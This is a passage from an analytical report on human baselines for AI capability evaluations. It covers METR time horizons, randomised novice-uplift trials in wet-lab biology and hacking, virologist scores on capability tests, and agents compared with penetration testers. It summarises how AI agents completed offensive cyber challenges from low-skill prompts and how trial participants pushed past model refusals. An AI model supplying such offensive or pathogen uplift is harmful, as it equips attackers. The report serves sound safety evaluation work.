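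METR also counts a model's failures against its horizon but leaves out people's failures when it times tasks, so a "two-hour task" is one that took about two hours for the people who completed it. When Kwa and colleagues applied the models' rules to the baseliners, their horizon came out at around 1.5 hours, far below the eight or so one would expect given that they could spend up to eight hours on a task. By that measure, OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of about 110 minutes, was already ahead of the professionals. Kwa and colleagues think the human figure is artificially low, because many of the failures seem to result from the way METR paid people, and they caution against comparing it directly with the models' horizons. They are probably right, but the result still means that a two-hour horizon is not evidence that a model would do worse than a professional who has eight hours.

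### Tasks too long to time

The eight-hour limit also restricts the range of the scale. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives the example of two tasks, one that takes people 1 to 10 hours and one that takes them 1 to 100, with every time in the range equally likely. If both have successful baselines, they will get about the same rating, because everyone who finishes does so in one to eight hours and anyone who would have needed longer is left out of the data.

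Models can now complete tasks long enough for this to matter. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and from 14 tasks of eight hours or more to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31, and estimated the times for the rest. Timing people on tasks this long is expensive. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR typically has about four people attempt each task. If each of them takes 40 hours, the 160 hours of work cost about $23,000 at the $143.61 an hour that Kwa and colleagues use for an expert engineer.

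Estimates of the best models' time horizons have become correspondingly uncertain. In January, METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729. When METR changed its task suite, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. A month later, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. If a developer had set a limit of 8 hours, or even 40, this result couldn't have shown whether the model exceeded it. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

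*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents METR's newest results. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds tasks with estimated human times far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. But most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so the scale is now least reliable for the models that most need testing.

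These horizons also apply to tasks that a computer can grade. Faisal describes investor Ramez Naam's analysis of data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published about their own work. Naam estimated that the horizon on real tasks, at an 80% success rate, was about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. Figures extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. A capture-the-flag task is much closer to METR's tasks than to everyday office work, so a developer shouldn't use the lower numbers to argue that a model is bad at hacking.

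### Counting the people who succeed

Evaluators can set a time limit and report what share of a defined group succeeds within it, instead of measuring how long people take. In the example of five attempts, 20% had solved the task after one hour, 40% after two and 60% after four. The share was still 60% after eight hours, when the last two people gave up. These percentages include the failures, so evaluators don't have to guess how long those people would have needed.

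The contributor's two tasks also have very different success rates, though they get about the same rating on METR's scale. About 78% of people would finish the 1-to-10-hour task within eight hours, but only 7% would finish the other in that time.

Success rates are a better choice than a time-based difficulty scale when a safety case claims that a model performs below a particular group, such as apprentices. The evaluator gives the model and the group the same tasks and compares the share each solves. The evaluator doesn't have to assume that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of time, or that the people who succeeded are typical of the group.

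A success rate can also show that a skill is rare, which completion times can't. Suppose one security professional in 20 spots a flaw in an encryption scheme within ten minutes, and the other 19 never find it. If only successful attempts count, this is a ten-minute task, the same as fixing a simple bug. A model that found such flaws would give attackers an ability they couldn't gain by working longer, but its time horizon might hardly change.

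Times are more useful than success rates when nearly everyone succeeds or when the tasks vary greatly in length. Almost all of METR's baseliners could answer both its two-second and its twenty-second questions, so success rates would barely distinguish the two kinds of question. METR's scale runs from seconds to many hours, so it can measure both GPT-2, which has a horizon of two seconds, and o3. On any single set of tasks, one of those models would probably have scored close to 0% or 100%.

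A time scale also needs fewer people per task. Two or three successes are enough for a rough time estimate, but a success rate based on four attempts can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Evaluators can pool results across tasks, so that five people who each attempt 20 tasks provide 100 attempts, but the pooled rate describes the whole suite rather than any one task. Success rates also depend on the time limit. A group that solves 20% of a suite in an hour might solve 60% in a day, and a threat actor with several weeks might solve more.

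An evaluator who records each attempt's time, outcome and reason for stopping can calculate both measures from the same data. With skilled people and well-matched tasks, the two measures will often rank tasks similarly. They are most likely to disagree when many people would never finish, no matter how much time they had. This is common among novices, for whom the success rate is often the only usable measure.

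## Measuring what novices can do, with and without AI

A novice baseline measures how many people with little or no training can do a task, given a search engine and enough time. If half of them succeed, the task takes no rare skill, and a model that can also do it adds little to what attackers already have. Tasks that hardly any novices can do are better tests of whether a model offers something new.

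Researchers can also use novices to test whether AI helps. In a randomised controlled trial, they assign novices by chance to two groups, or arms, so the more able people are unlikely to end up mostly in one arm. The control arm has only the internet, and its results are the novice baseline. The other arm also has AI models, and the difference between the two arms' results is the uplift.

Without a control arm, researchers can easily credit AI with things that novices could have done anyway. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that in AISI's internal studies, novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. In announcing AISI's report, the UK government said this work "would previously have been out of reach". To establish that, someone also has to watch novices attempt the same work without AI. When Active Site, a non-profit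 that evaluates AI in biology, did this, novices without AI performed better at part of the work than the researchers had expected.

### Novices at the laboratory bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports Active Site's trial. In the summer of 2025, 153 adults from the Boston area had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The trial counted people as novices if they had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological sciences, so the trial measured a baseline for students, which may be higher than the baseline for the general public.

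The participants attempted five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Three of the tasks made up the core workflow. Participants knew the goal of each task but received no instructions for reaching it, and they could try each task as often as they liked. Their only training was in safety and in using AI, the latter a four-hour course that everyone took before being assigned to an arm. The 77 people in the AI arm could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results didn't know which arm a sample came from.

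Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core workflow. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favor about 6% of the time, so the result narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

The gap was clearer among people who attended at least 35 sessions, with success rates of 80% with AI and 63% without. Comparing only those who stayed can mislead, because AI may affect who gives up. But the arms lost 13 and 12 people, so this probably didn't distort the result much. The AI arm also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average.

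Hong and colleagues had expected novices to find cell culture difficult, because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the control arm succeeded with the internet alone. An evaluator who saw only the AI arm, where over two thirds succeeded, might have concluded that AI was replacing the mentor.

AI seems to have helped people get further even when they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI arm had the higher completion rate at 21 of them. They also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI makes success less likely, to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons they had planned.

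Experts had expected a much larger effect. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Hong and colleagues report that the survey's forecasts for the core workflow were 27% with AI and 12% without. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026).

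Between weeks two and eight, participants in the AI arm came to think that AI had helped them less, while those in the control arm became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both arms rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. Heavier use of AI didn't predict success at cell culture, so the weak result isn't simply due to people ignoring the models.

### The same kind of knowledge on a screen

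A second trial, on written and coding tasks, found a large effect with models from about the same time. The data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio conducted the trial, described in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). They defined novices as people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, and relied on participants' own accounts of their backgrounds.

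The study had two groups of novices. Ten people with degrees outside science and engineering, in subjects such as English and film, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between working with and without AI, so each person's results with AI could be compared with their own results without it. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program in Python, typically did one long coding task each, either with or without AI. The time limits ranged from 1.5 hours for most questions to 13 hours for the longest task.

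Novices did better with AI on seven of the eight benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). These are some of the average scores:

| Test | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5% | 28% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10% | 41% |
| One coding task from the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | 17% | 78% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58% | 53% |

The exception, Long-Form Virology, shows how much uplift depends on what the control arm has. Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the published paper the problem is based on. They suspect that this removed much of the advantage of having AI, because nobody had to find the paper. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is weak evidence.

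Zhang and colleagues summarise their study by saying that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, so the novices' 5% accuracy without AI means odds of about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.22, or about 18% accuracy, close to the "over 17%" in the paper. The novices were therefore about three and a half times as accurate with AI. If they had scored 50% without it, the same odds ratio would have raised their accuracy to 81%, only 1.6 times as high.

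Comparing this figure with Active Site's 1.4 exaggerates the disagreement, because 1.4 is a ratio of success rates. In the laboratory's cell culture task, AI multiplied the success rate by 1.25 but the odds of success by 1.8. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift study" as a main term partly because the label doesn't specify which quantity a study estimates. Even in the same units, uplift was much larger on the written tests than in the laboratory.

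With AI, the novices also outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, although the experts had much less time per question. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them. On a test of molecular biology, novices with AI scored 25% and the best model alone scored 49%. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology research questions, the scores were 42% and 61%. Vaccaro and colleagues' synergy ratio, which compares people using AI with whichever does better alone, the people or the AI, is about 0.5 for the first test and 0.7 for the second.

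The novices seem to have lost points by overruling the models or using them badly. Most tried to check the models' answers, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Novices with AI most clearly outperformed the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, where they scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. But this comparison used only 18 questions, and a few participants found the full text of some questions online, so it is poor evidence that novices improve on the models.

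### How much of the gap comes from working by hand

The results may differ because laboratory work requires manual skill, which a chatbot can't supply. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two trials, interprets the difference as a sign that AI may help novices much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The participants' preference for YouTube fits this explanation, since a video can demonstrate a technique more directly than a written answer can.

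The two studies also differ in who formulates the question. In the written study, experts had turned a practical problem into a precise question with all the relevant details, which a novice could paste into a chat window. In the laboratory, novices had to notice that something had gone wrong and work out which details mattered before they could ask for help. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may also fail to recognise a wrong answer or to see what they should ask next. A high score on expert-written questions may therefore overstate how much a model helps someone who couldn't have written them.

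The models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND of the AI arm's conversations and laboratory notebooks. The reanalysis covered one of the core tasks, in which participants have to choose the right materials and method before starting any work by hand. A model can do this part entirely on a computer, so a lack of manual skill can't explain errors in it.

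The original analysis may have understated how well people in the AI arm did at the hands-on work, which it made look like the main obstacle. Of the 77 people in that arm, 60 requested materials, and the analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Only 12 succeeded at the task, which implied that about four in five failed at the hands-on work. But many participants had requested several materials, only some of which were right. According to their notebooks, only 33 used the right ones in their last attempt, and 29 of those also used a suitable method. The success rate in the hands-on part could therefore be as high as 12 out of 29, or 41%.

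That figure is probably too high as an estimate for everyone in the arm. The 29 may have been more capable or more careful than the others, who might have failed at the bench even with the right materials. Still, about half of the people who requested materials had no chance of succeeding, because they made a mistake at a step that required no manual skill.

This affects how long the trial's reassuring result will hold, because a better chatbot would have changed little if manual skill had been the only obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held people back, and that they handle badly written questions, which novices are especially likely to ask, much better. Rodriguez and colleagues expect trials with newer models to find greater uplift. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* likewise describes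 the trial as a snapshot of AI in mid-2025. A developer therefore can't cite the trial as evidence that a 2026 model gives novices little help.

It is less clear who gains the most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. In Hong and colleagues' cell culture task, the effect of AI didn't depend detectably on prior experience of biology. But everyone in their trial had little such experience, so it could hardly have detected a difference between novices and people with real training.

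### From chatbots to agents

A trial found that chatbots gave little uplift in hacking, even though hacking involves no manual work to hold novices back. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the study, which RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants included novices and more technical people, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Half had access to AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of challenges that together make up a complete intrusion.

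Nearly everyone failed the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Most uplift estimates weren't statistically significant, so Aguirre and colleagues treat the larger gain among novices as limited evidence that AI narrows the gap between skill levels. The gain alone doesn't show how often novices succeeded, since 18 points could be a rise from 2% to 20% or from 60% to 78%.

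The novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, more than it improved their work throughout. That could still matter for security if AI keeps people going who would otherwise have given up at the start.

Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but neither difference was statistically significant. If AI enabled some slower people to finish, their times would lower the AI group's average speed, and these figures would understate the benefit.

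The models' safeguards also hindered participants. Half of those with AI had a model refuse to answer at least once, and 40% of that group needed three or more follow-up requests. A company can reasonably count this as a benefit of its safeguards. But an inability argument can't rely on safeguards, so for that purpose the trial may understate how much the models can help a novice.

Other evidence also suggests that AI helps weaker hackers most. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports on a 72-hour competition between 120 teams using AI agents under human supervision and 958 human-only teams. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams, and the advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. However, the agents were not randomly assigned, and teams that chose to use them may have been more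 skilled or committed to begin with.

In April 2026, a month before publishing its trial, RAND tested newer models on the same challenges. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models carry out commands on a computer, solved every challenge when run with Sonnet and Opus 4.6. Each took under an hour, and the total cost was less than $20. The human participants, who had eight hours and chatbots from 2025, almost never solved the harder challenges.

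The researchers used simple prompts that required no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and intervened only when a process stopped responding. They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. No novices took part in the retest, so this is an inference, but the agent needed so little from its user that it is hard to see where a novice would fail. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reports a real case in which an unskilled attacker breached 14 companies by having the agents do the work.

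In the retest, one model used progress that a different model had already made in breaking into the target, so its task was easier than the human participants'. This makes the comparison slightly less fair, but it can't explain the overall result, because the other model had to make that progress first.

The retest changed both the models and how they were used, so it can't show how much each change contributed. RAND could have separated the two effects by giving novices the 2026 models as chatbots, or by running the 2025 models as agents. Both changes probably mattered. A person using a chatbot has to understand its advice, carry it out, and report what happened accurately enough to get useful advice for the next step. An agent does all of this itself, which largely eliminates the losses that Zhang and colleagues saw when novices worked with models.

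For work on a computer, the best estimate of what a novice can do with AI may be the model's own score as an agent. Laboratory trials with chatbots remain more informative, because a person still has to do the work by hand unless they have access to equipment that an AI can control. But METR notes that in-depth studies often don't fit into commercial release cycles. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025 and its results came out the following February, so developers had to make decisions about newer models while the latest evidence was about older ones.

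### When almost nobody succeeds

Almost everyone failed in the laboratory and on the harder hacking chains, with or without AI, which limits how much the AI could have helped. If 27% of novices with AI could complete Active Site's core workflow, as the forecasters predicted, the chance of seeing four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots didn't enable a quarter of such novices to do this work in 156 hours.

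The trial is much weaker evidence that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the control arm's actual rate of 6.6%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%. It would have missed even a tripling of the odds about a quarter of the time.

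A final success rate can also hide the help AI gives with part of the work. Suppose, as an invented example, that a workflow has three stages and 40% of the people who reach each stage pass it. Only 6.4% finish, or about 5 people in a group of 77. If AI raises the success rate at the first stage from 40% to 60%, 9.6% finish, or about 7 people. A trial of this size could not distinguish those two extra people from chance, even though 50% more people passed the first stage with AI.

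When nobody succeeds in either arm, the uplift ratio is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The AI may have been useless, or it may have helped novices reach the last step, where they all failed. These possibilities have very different implications for the next model. RAND's participants almost never solved the harder challenges in late 2025, and their results did not indicate that an agent would solve them all a few months later.

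A low success rate can still mean that some novices are able to do the work. Five of the 76 people in Active Site's control arm completed the core workflow with no AI and no teacher. They had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to combine the tasks into one project, so this is far from showing that one novice in 15 could make a virus. But a safety case that assumes no novice can succeed without AI would be wrong about this simplified version of the work.

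Evaluators can learn more by recording how far each person gets, as Hong and colleagues did with their 22 steps. They can also run a larger pilot to find out how hard the tasks are, or give people more time. Aguirre and colleagues recommend concentrating on bottleneck tasks, where a little uplift could quickly lead to more successful attacks. Such a task is most informative when some novices succeed without AI and many don't. At Active Site, cell culture came closest to this. Its control arm succeeded about half the time, and it was the only task on which the difference between the arms approached statistical significance.

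## Measuring what professionals and experts can do

Novices with only the internet scored 5% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggests that the test requires expertise. But virologists scored only 22%. On this and many other tests with expert baselines, leading models now score well above the experts. Comparisons with these baselines increasingly show that a model has a skill, so they rarely help a developer argue that its strongest model lacks one.

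### Virologists on virology questions

SecureBio, which helped run the novice trial on written biology tasks, built the Virology Capabilities Test to measure the practical knowledge virologists need when an experiment goes wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with that model, describes the format. Virologists with doctorates, or studying for them, wrote and reviewed the 322 questions. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with a picture, and lists four to ten statements about it. To get credit, a person or model has to select every true statement and no false ones.

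*Virology Capabilities Test* by Götting, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) introduced the test. OpenAI's card cites the paper's expert scores, which averaged 22.1% across 36 virologists, with a 78th percentile of 30.8%. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an expert score of 21.1%, but for a different set of questions. Reflection AI used only the 107 questions that don't require images, from a revised version of the test with 279 questions.

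The virologists answered questions from their own specialties. Zhang et al. report that experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

SecureBio has three related tests. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test has 100 questions about laboratory work with viruses that biosecurity experts consider especially open to misuse, including influenza viruses, coronaviruses and poxviruses. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers techniques that any molecular biology laboratory needs. On both tests, experts answered questions matched to their expertise. World-Class Biology has 96 open-ended questions about things that SecureBio says only a handful of leading experts know.

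The table compares the experts with two models from 2026. Beam is Reflection AI's model, which anyone can download, and GPT-5.5 is an OpenAI model that SecureBio tested in April.

| Test | Experts | Beam | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22% (average) | 52% (revised version, text-only questions) | 52% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | About 31% (median) | 61% | 65% |
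| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | About 33% (median) | 48.5% | 56% |
| World-Class Biology | About 14% (average) | 38% | 53% |

GPT-5.5 outperformed every expert on the first three tests. On World-Class Biology it outperformed all but one, who had answered only two questions. Less capable models can also outperform the typical expert. Reflection AI ran the pathogen test on 13 open models, and the weakest scored 48%, well above the experts' median.

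The expert score of 22% is the average for a panel of virologists who each answered questions matched to their specialism. A virologist who has only worked on influenza would probably score lower on the whole test. A model answers every question, so one that scores 22% probably knows more virology overall than a typical member of the panel, even though it only equals the panel's average.

### Why experts get so few questions right

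The experts' score of 22% is low largely because they got credit for a question only if they judged every statement in it correctly. Suppose a question has seven statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 80% of the time. The chance of getting all seven right is 0.8⁷, or 21%, about what the experts scored. Someone who judges 92% of statements correctly would score 56%, which is GPT-6 Astra's score in OpenAI's test. The experts may therefore have known most of the material, and the model's lead on individual statements may be much smaller than its lead on whole questions.

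The rule also makes guessing almost useless, because a person who guessed at seven statements would get them all right less than 1% of the time. A score of 22% on this test therefore reflects real expertise. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, people with doctorates in the wrong field also scored 22%, which was no better than guessing.

Extra time may also explain some of the lead that novices with AI had over experts in Zhang and colleagues' trial. The novices had up to 90 minutes for each virology question, at least three times as long as the experts. But novices without AI had the same time limit and did far worse than the experts, so the extra time did not make up for their lack of training.

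Short time limits and the ban on consulting colleagues make the expert score lower than what virologists could achieve at work, where they can spend a day on a problem and ask colleagues for help. This makes a model look stronger by comparison, which is the safer error in an inability argument. It's a bigger problem for a claim that the model has overtaken virologists in general.

A low score may also mean that the experts' specialisms are narrower than the questions. A virologist who grows viruses in cell cultures every week may never have used the cell line in the question, and SecureBio deliberately included knowledge that people pick up through practice. The purpose of World-Class Biology is to test this kind of specialised knowledge, so its 14% average mainly shows that few biologists have it. A model that scores 53% can give most of its users knowledge they couldn't get by asking an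 ordinary expert.

An evaluator could separate these explanations by giving some of the experts several hours per question. Scores that barely rose would mean the knowledge is rare, while scores that doubled would mean the original test largely measured speed. Having a second group of specialists check the answer key would also help, because errors in the key lower the scores of experts who answer correctly. Faulty questions are unlikely to explain most of the experts' errors on the virology test, though, since Astra's answers matched the key on more than half of the questions.

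Expert scores also depend on how hard a test is designed to be. AISI wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, on experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general knowledge, and designed them to be difficult. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* gives expert scores of 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. The experts had doctorates in the subject or equivalent professional experience. The biology questions may be harder, so the difference in scores doesn't show that chemists know their subject better than biologists do.

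Models first passed the experts' biology score of 38% in early 2024, and by late 2025 AISI found that they exceeded it by up to 60%. This is a relative figure, so the best model scored about 61% (1.6 times 38%) and still got more than a third of the questions wrong. In 2022, models had scored about 40% below the experts, or roughly 23%.

### One expert, a top expert or several together

OpenAI uses expert scores to decide whether a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. It reasons that novices' main obstacle is a lack of practical laboratory knowledge, which a model that can troubleshoot experiments like an expert may provide. OpenAI compares the model with the 80th percentile of experts on three of its four tests, and with the experts' consensus on the fourth.

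| Test | Expert mark | GPT-6 Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% (about the 80th percentile of 36 virologists) | 56% | 63% |
| ProtocolQA, 108 questions on errors in published protocols | 54% (80th percentile of 19 scientists) | 41% | 45% |
| TroubleshootingBench, 156 questions on unpublished protocols | 36% (80th percentile of 12 scientists) | 48% | 63% |
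| Tacit knowledge, 60 multiple-choice questions | 80% (experts' consensus) | 63% | 90% |

The last column counts refusals as correct, which gives an upper limit on the score. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model knows the answer. On the tacit knowledge test, Astra refused 16 questions, which accounts for the gap between 63% and 90%. It got 38 of the other 44 right, or 86%, so it would probably have passed the 80% mark if it had answered every question.

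The choice of mark matters most for models that score close to it. A model that scored 27% on the virology test would miss OpenAI's mark but outperform the average virologist. Such a model could already be dangerous, because OpenAI is concerned about help for novices, who usually have no virologist to ask.

A consensus mark is even stricter. OpenAI takes the experts' most common answer to each question and counts how often it is correct, so individual experts' mistakes can cancel out. Suppose five experts answer questions with four options. Each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are spread evenly over the other three options. Their most common answer will be right about 81% of the time. An 80% consensus score could therefore come from experts who each score about 60%. A model that scored 63% would then do slightly better than a typical expert but fall far below the consensus mark.

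Pooling answers doesn't always raise the score. If most experts share the same misconception, their most common answer is wrong, even if a few know the right one. But on a test where most experts are usually right, the consensus is closer to what a research group could do than to what one member could do. A developer that wants to show its model is weaker than an expert should therefore compare it with individual experts.

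ProtocolQA is the exception in OpenAI's results, because Astra fell below the mark even with refusals counted as correct. This is surprising because its questions concern glaring errors in well-known procedures, while TroubleshootingBench, on which Astra beat the experts' mark, uses subtler errors in procedures that aren't available online. As expected, humans scored higher on ProtocolQA (54%) than on TroubleshootingBench (36%). Astra's result may reflect something incidental about how people wrote or graded the answers. It also doesn't show that Astra is worse than an average scientist, since the mark is the 80th percentile.

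OpenAI concluded that it should treat Astra as able to help novices in this way. It is also considering retiring the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench, because models may now score too close to the maximum for either test to be very informative.

Anthropic similarly judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon, but that it falls short of the company's next threshold, which is functionally replacing rare expert talent. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* explains that Anthropic's biological assessment now focuses on whether models can replace expert researchers or substantially speed them up.

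The average virologist's score is too low a bar for showing that a model cannot replace a leading scientist. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview scored 57% on the virology test, over two and a half times the expert average, but did not treat this as proof that the model could replace one. A task from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, provides a more relevant comparison. It tests how well the model can predict whether a biological sequence will work. Mythos Preview's average result was above the 75th percentile of people from the top of the US labour market in machine learning and biology, and it was the first model to nearly match the leading experts. It is still possible to argue that the model falls short of those experts, but the gap on this task is small.

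### Timing security experts

For hacking, AISI mostly uses the time experts need to complete a task as its baseline. Its narrow cyber suite consists of self-contained tasks in which the solver finds and exploits weaknesses in a target system, for example by working out how a program functions without access to its source code. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* calculates time horizons by METR's method, usually at an 80% success rate. It uses measured times for over a third of the tasks and experts' estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

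A short time horizon can support the argument that a model is unable to carry out an attack. If the attack would take an expert two days, a model that becomes unreliable on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes is unlikely to complete it alone. However, AISI estimated in February 2026 that horizons had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend.

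The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five every time within AISI's token limit, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. Without that limit, models succeed so often across the suite that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

AISI has only a few human times for the six longest tasks, and other experts might be faster or slower than the people it timed. If a model solved half of these tasks, errors in those times would change its estimated time horizon. When a model solves all of them, more accurate times would make its achievement look somewhat larger or smaller but wouldn't show the limit of its ability. Finding that limit requires harder tasks, which AISI is building. Expert baselines for tasks that take several days will cost far more.

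OpenAI had the same problem with its own tests. It retired its internal capture-the-flag tasks and a set based on publicly known vulnerabilities because models were scoring too close to the maximum. A developer can still use suites like these to show that a small or old model is weaker than a professional. But the expert times now show that the leading models can do work that would take a specialist most of a day.

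### Ten professionals on a live network

Self-contained tasks leave out much of what makes real hacking difficult, such as deciding which of thousands of machines to look at. In the Stanford-led study *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared people and agents on a large university's working computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines. Ten professionals did a penetration test, which means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

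The researchers recruited participants through referrals, security communities and professional organisations, asked about their certifications and the vulnerabilities they had published, and paid them $2,000 each. They gave each participant a student-level account and asked them to commit at least ten hours. The researchers gave the agents the same type of virtual machine, and counted only the first ten hours of the longest runs.

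Each valid finding earned points for how hard it was to detect and exploit, plus 1 to 8 points for its severity. One common finding was a server management system that still had its default password. Detecting it earned 3 points, exploiting it earned 3, and its critical severity added 8, for a total of 14. Someone who only confirmed that the weakness existed lost 0.6 points, a fifth of the exploitation points, instead of gaining 3, for a total of 10.4.

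These are the scores of the agents and some of the professionals:

| Participant | Score |
|---|---|
| Best professional | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 95.2 |
| Median of the ten professionals | 59.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 38.6 |
| Weakest professional | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 19.4 |

ARTEMIS, Codex and CyAgent are scaffolds, and Lin and colleagues built ARTEMIS for the study. Its supervisor delegates work to other agents, and a separate step tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. With a mix of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, ARTEMIS outperformed nine of the ten professionals. The tenth had studied the network from outside before the timed test began.

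The ranking depends partly on the scoring formula. If only severity counted, a different professional would have come first, but the better version of ARTEMIS would still have been second. If only technical difficulty counted, it would have been third. Two of that version's 11 submissions were invalid, while eight of the ten professionals submitted only valid findings.

GPT-5's results show how an inability argument can go wrong. The model scored below all ten professionals with CyAgent but beat five of them with ARTEMIS. An evaluator who had tried only CyAgent would have underestimated the model, despite having an expert baseline, a realistic target and a clear result. A capture-the-flag test would not have revealed the problem either. On Cybench, a public set of such tasks, GPT-5 scored 46% with CyAgent and 49% with ARTEMIS, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance.

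ARTEMIS also missed a vulnerability that eight of the ten professionals found, which let them take control of Windows machines through a web page that required no password. ARTEMIS had trouble with graphical interfaces and reported only minor flaws in the same system. When the researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints about four vulnerabilities it had missed, including this one, it found each of them at least once. It could carry out the attacks but had mostly failed to notice where to look. However, both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that none of the professionals got into. The professionals gave up because modern browsers refused to load its login page.

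The test was easier than a real attack in that the university's IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. But the professionals had only ten hours, and penetration tests usually last one to two weeks, so the results understate what they can do. With only ten professionals, the study was too small for meaningful tests of statistical significance. The agents used models from 2025, so their scores probably understate what current agents can do.

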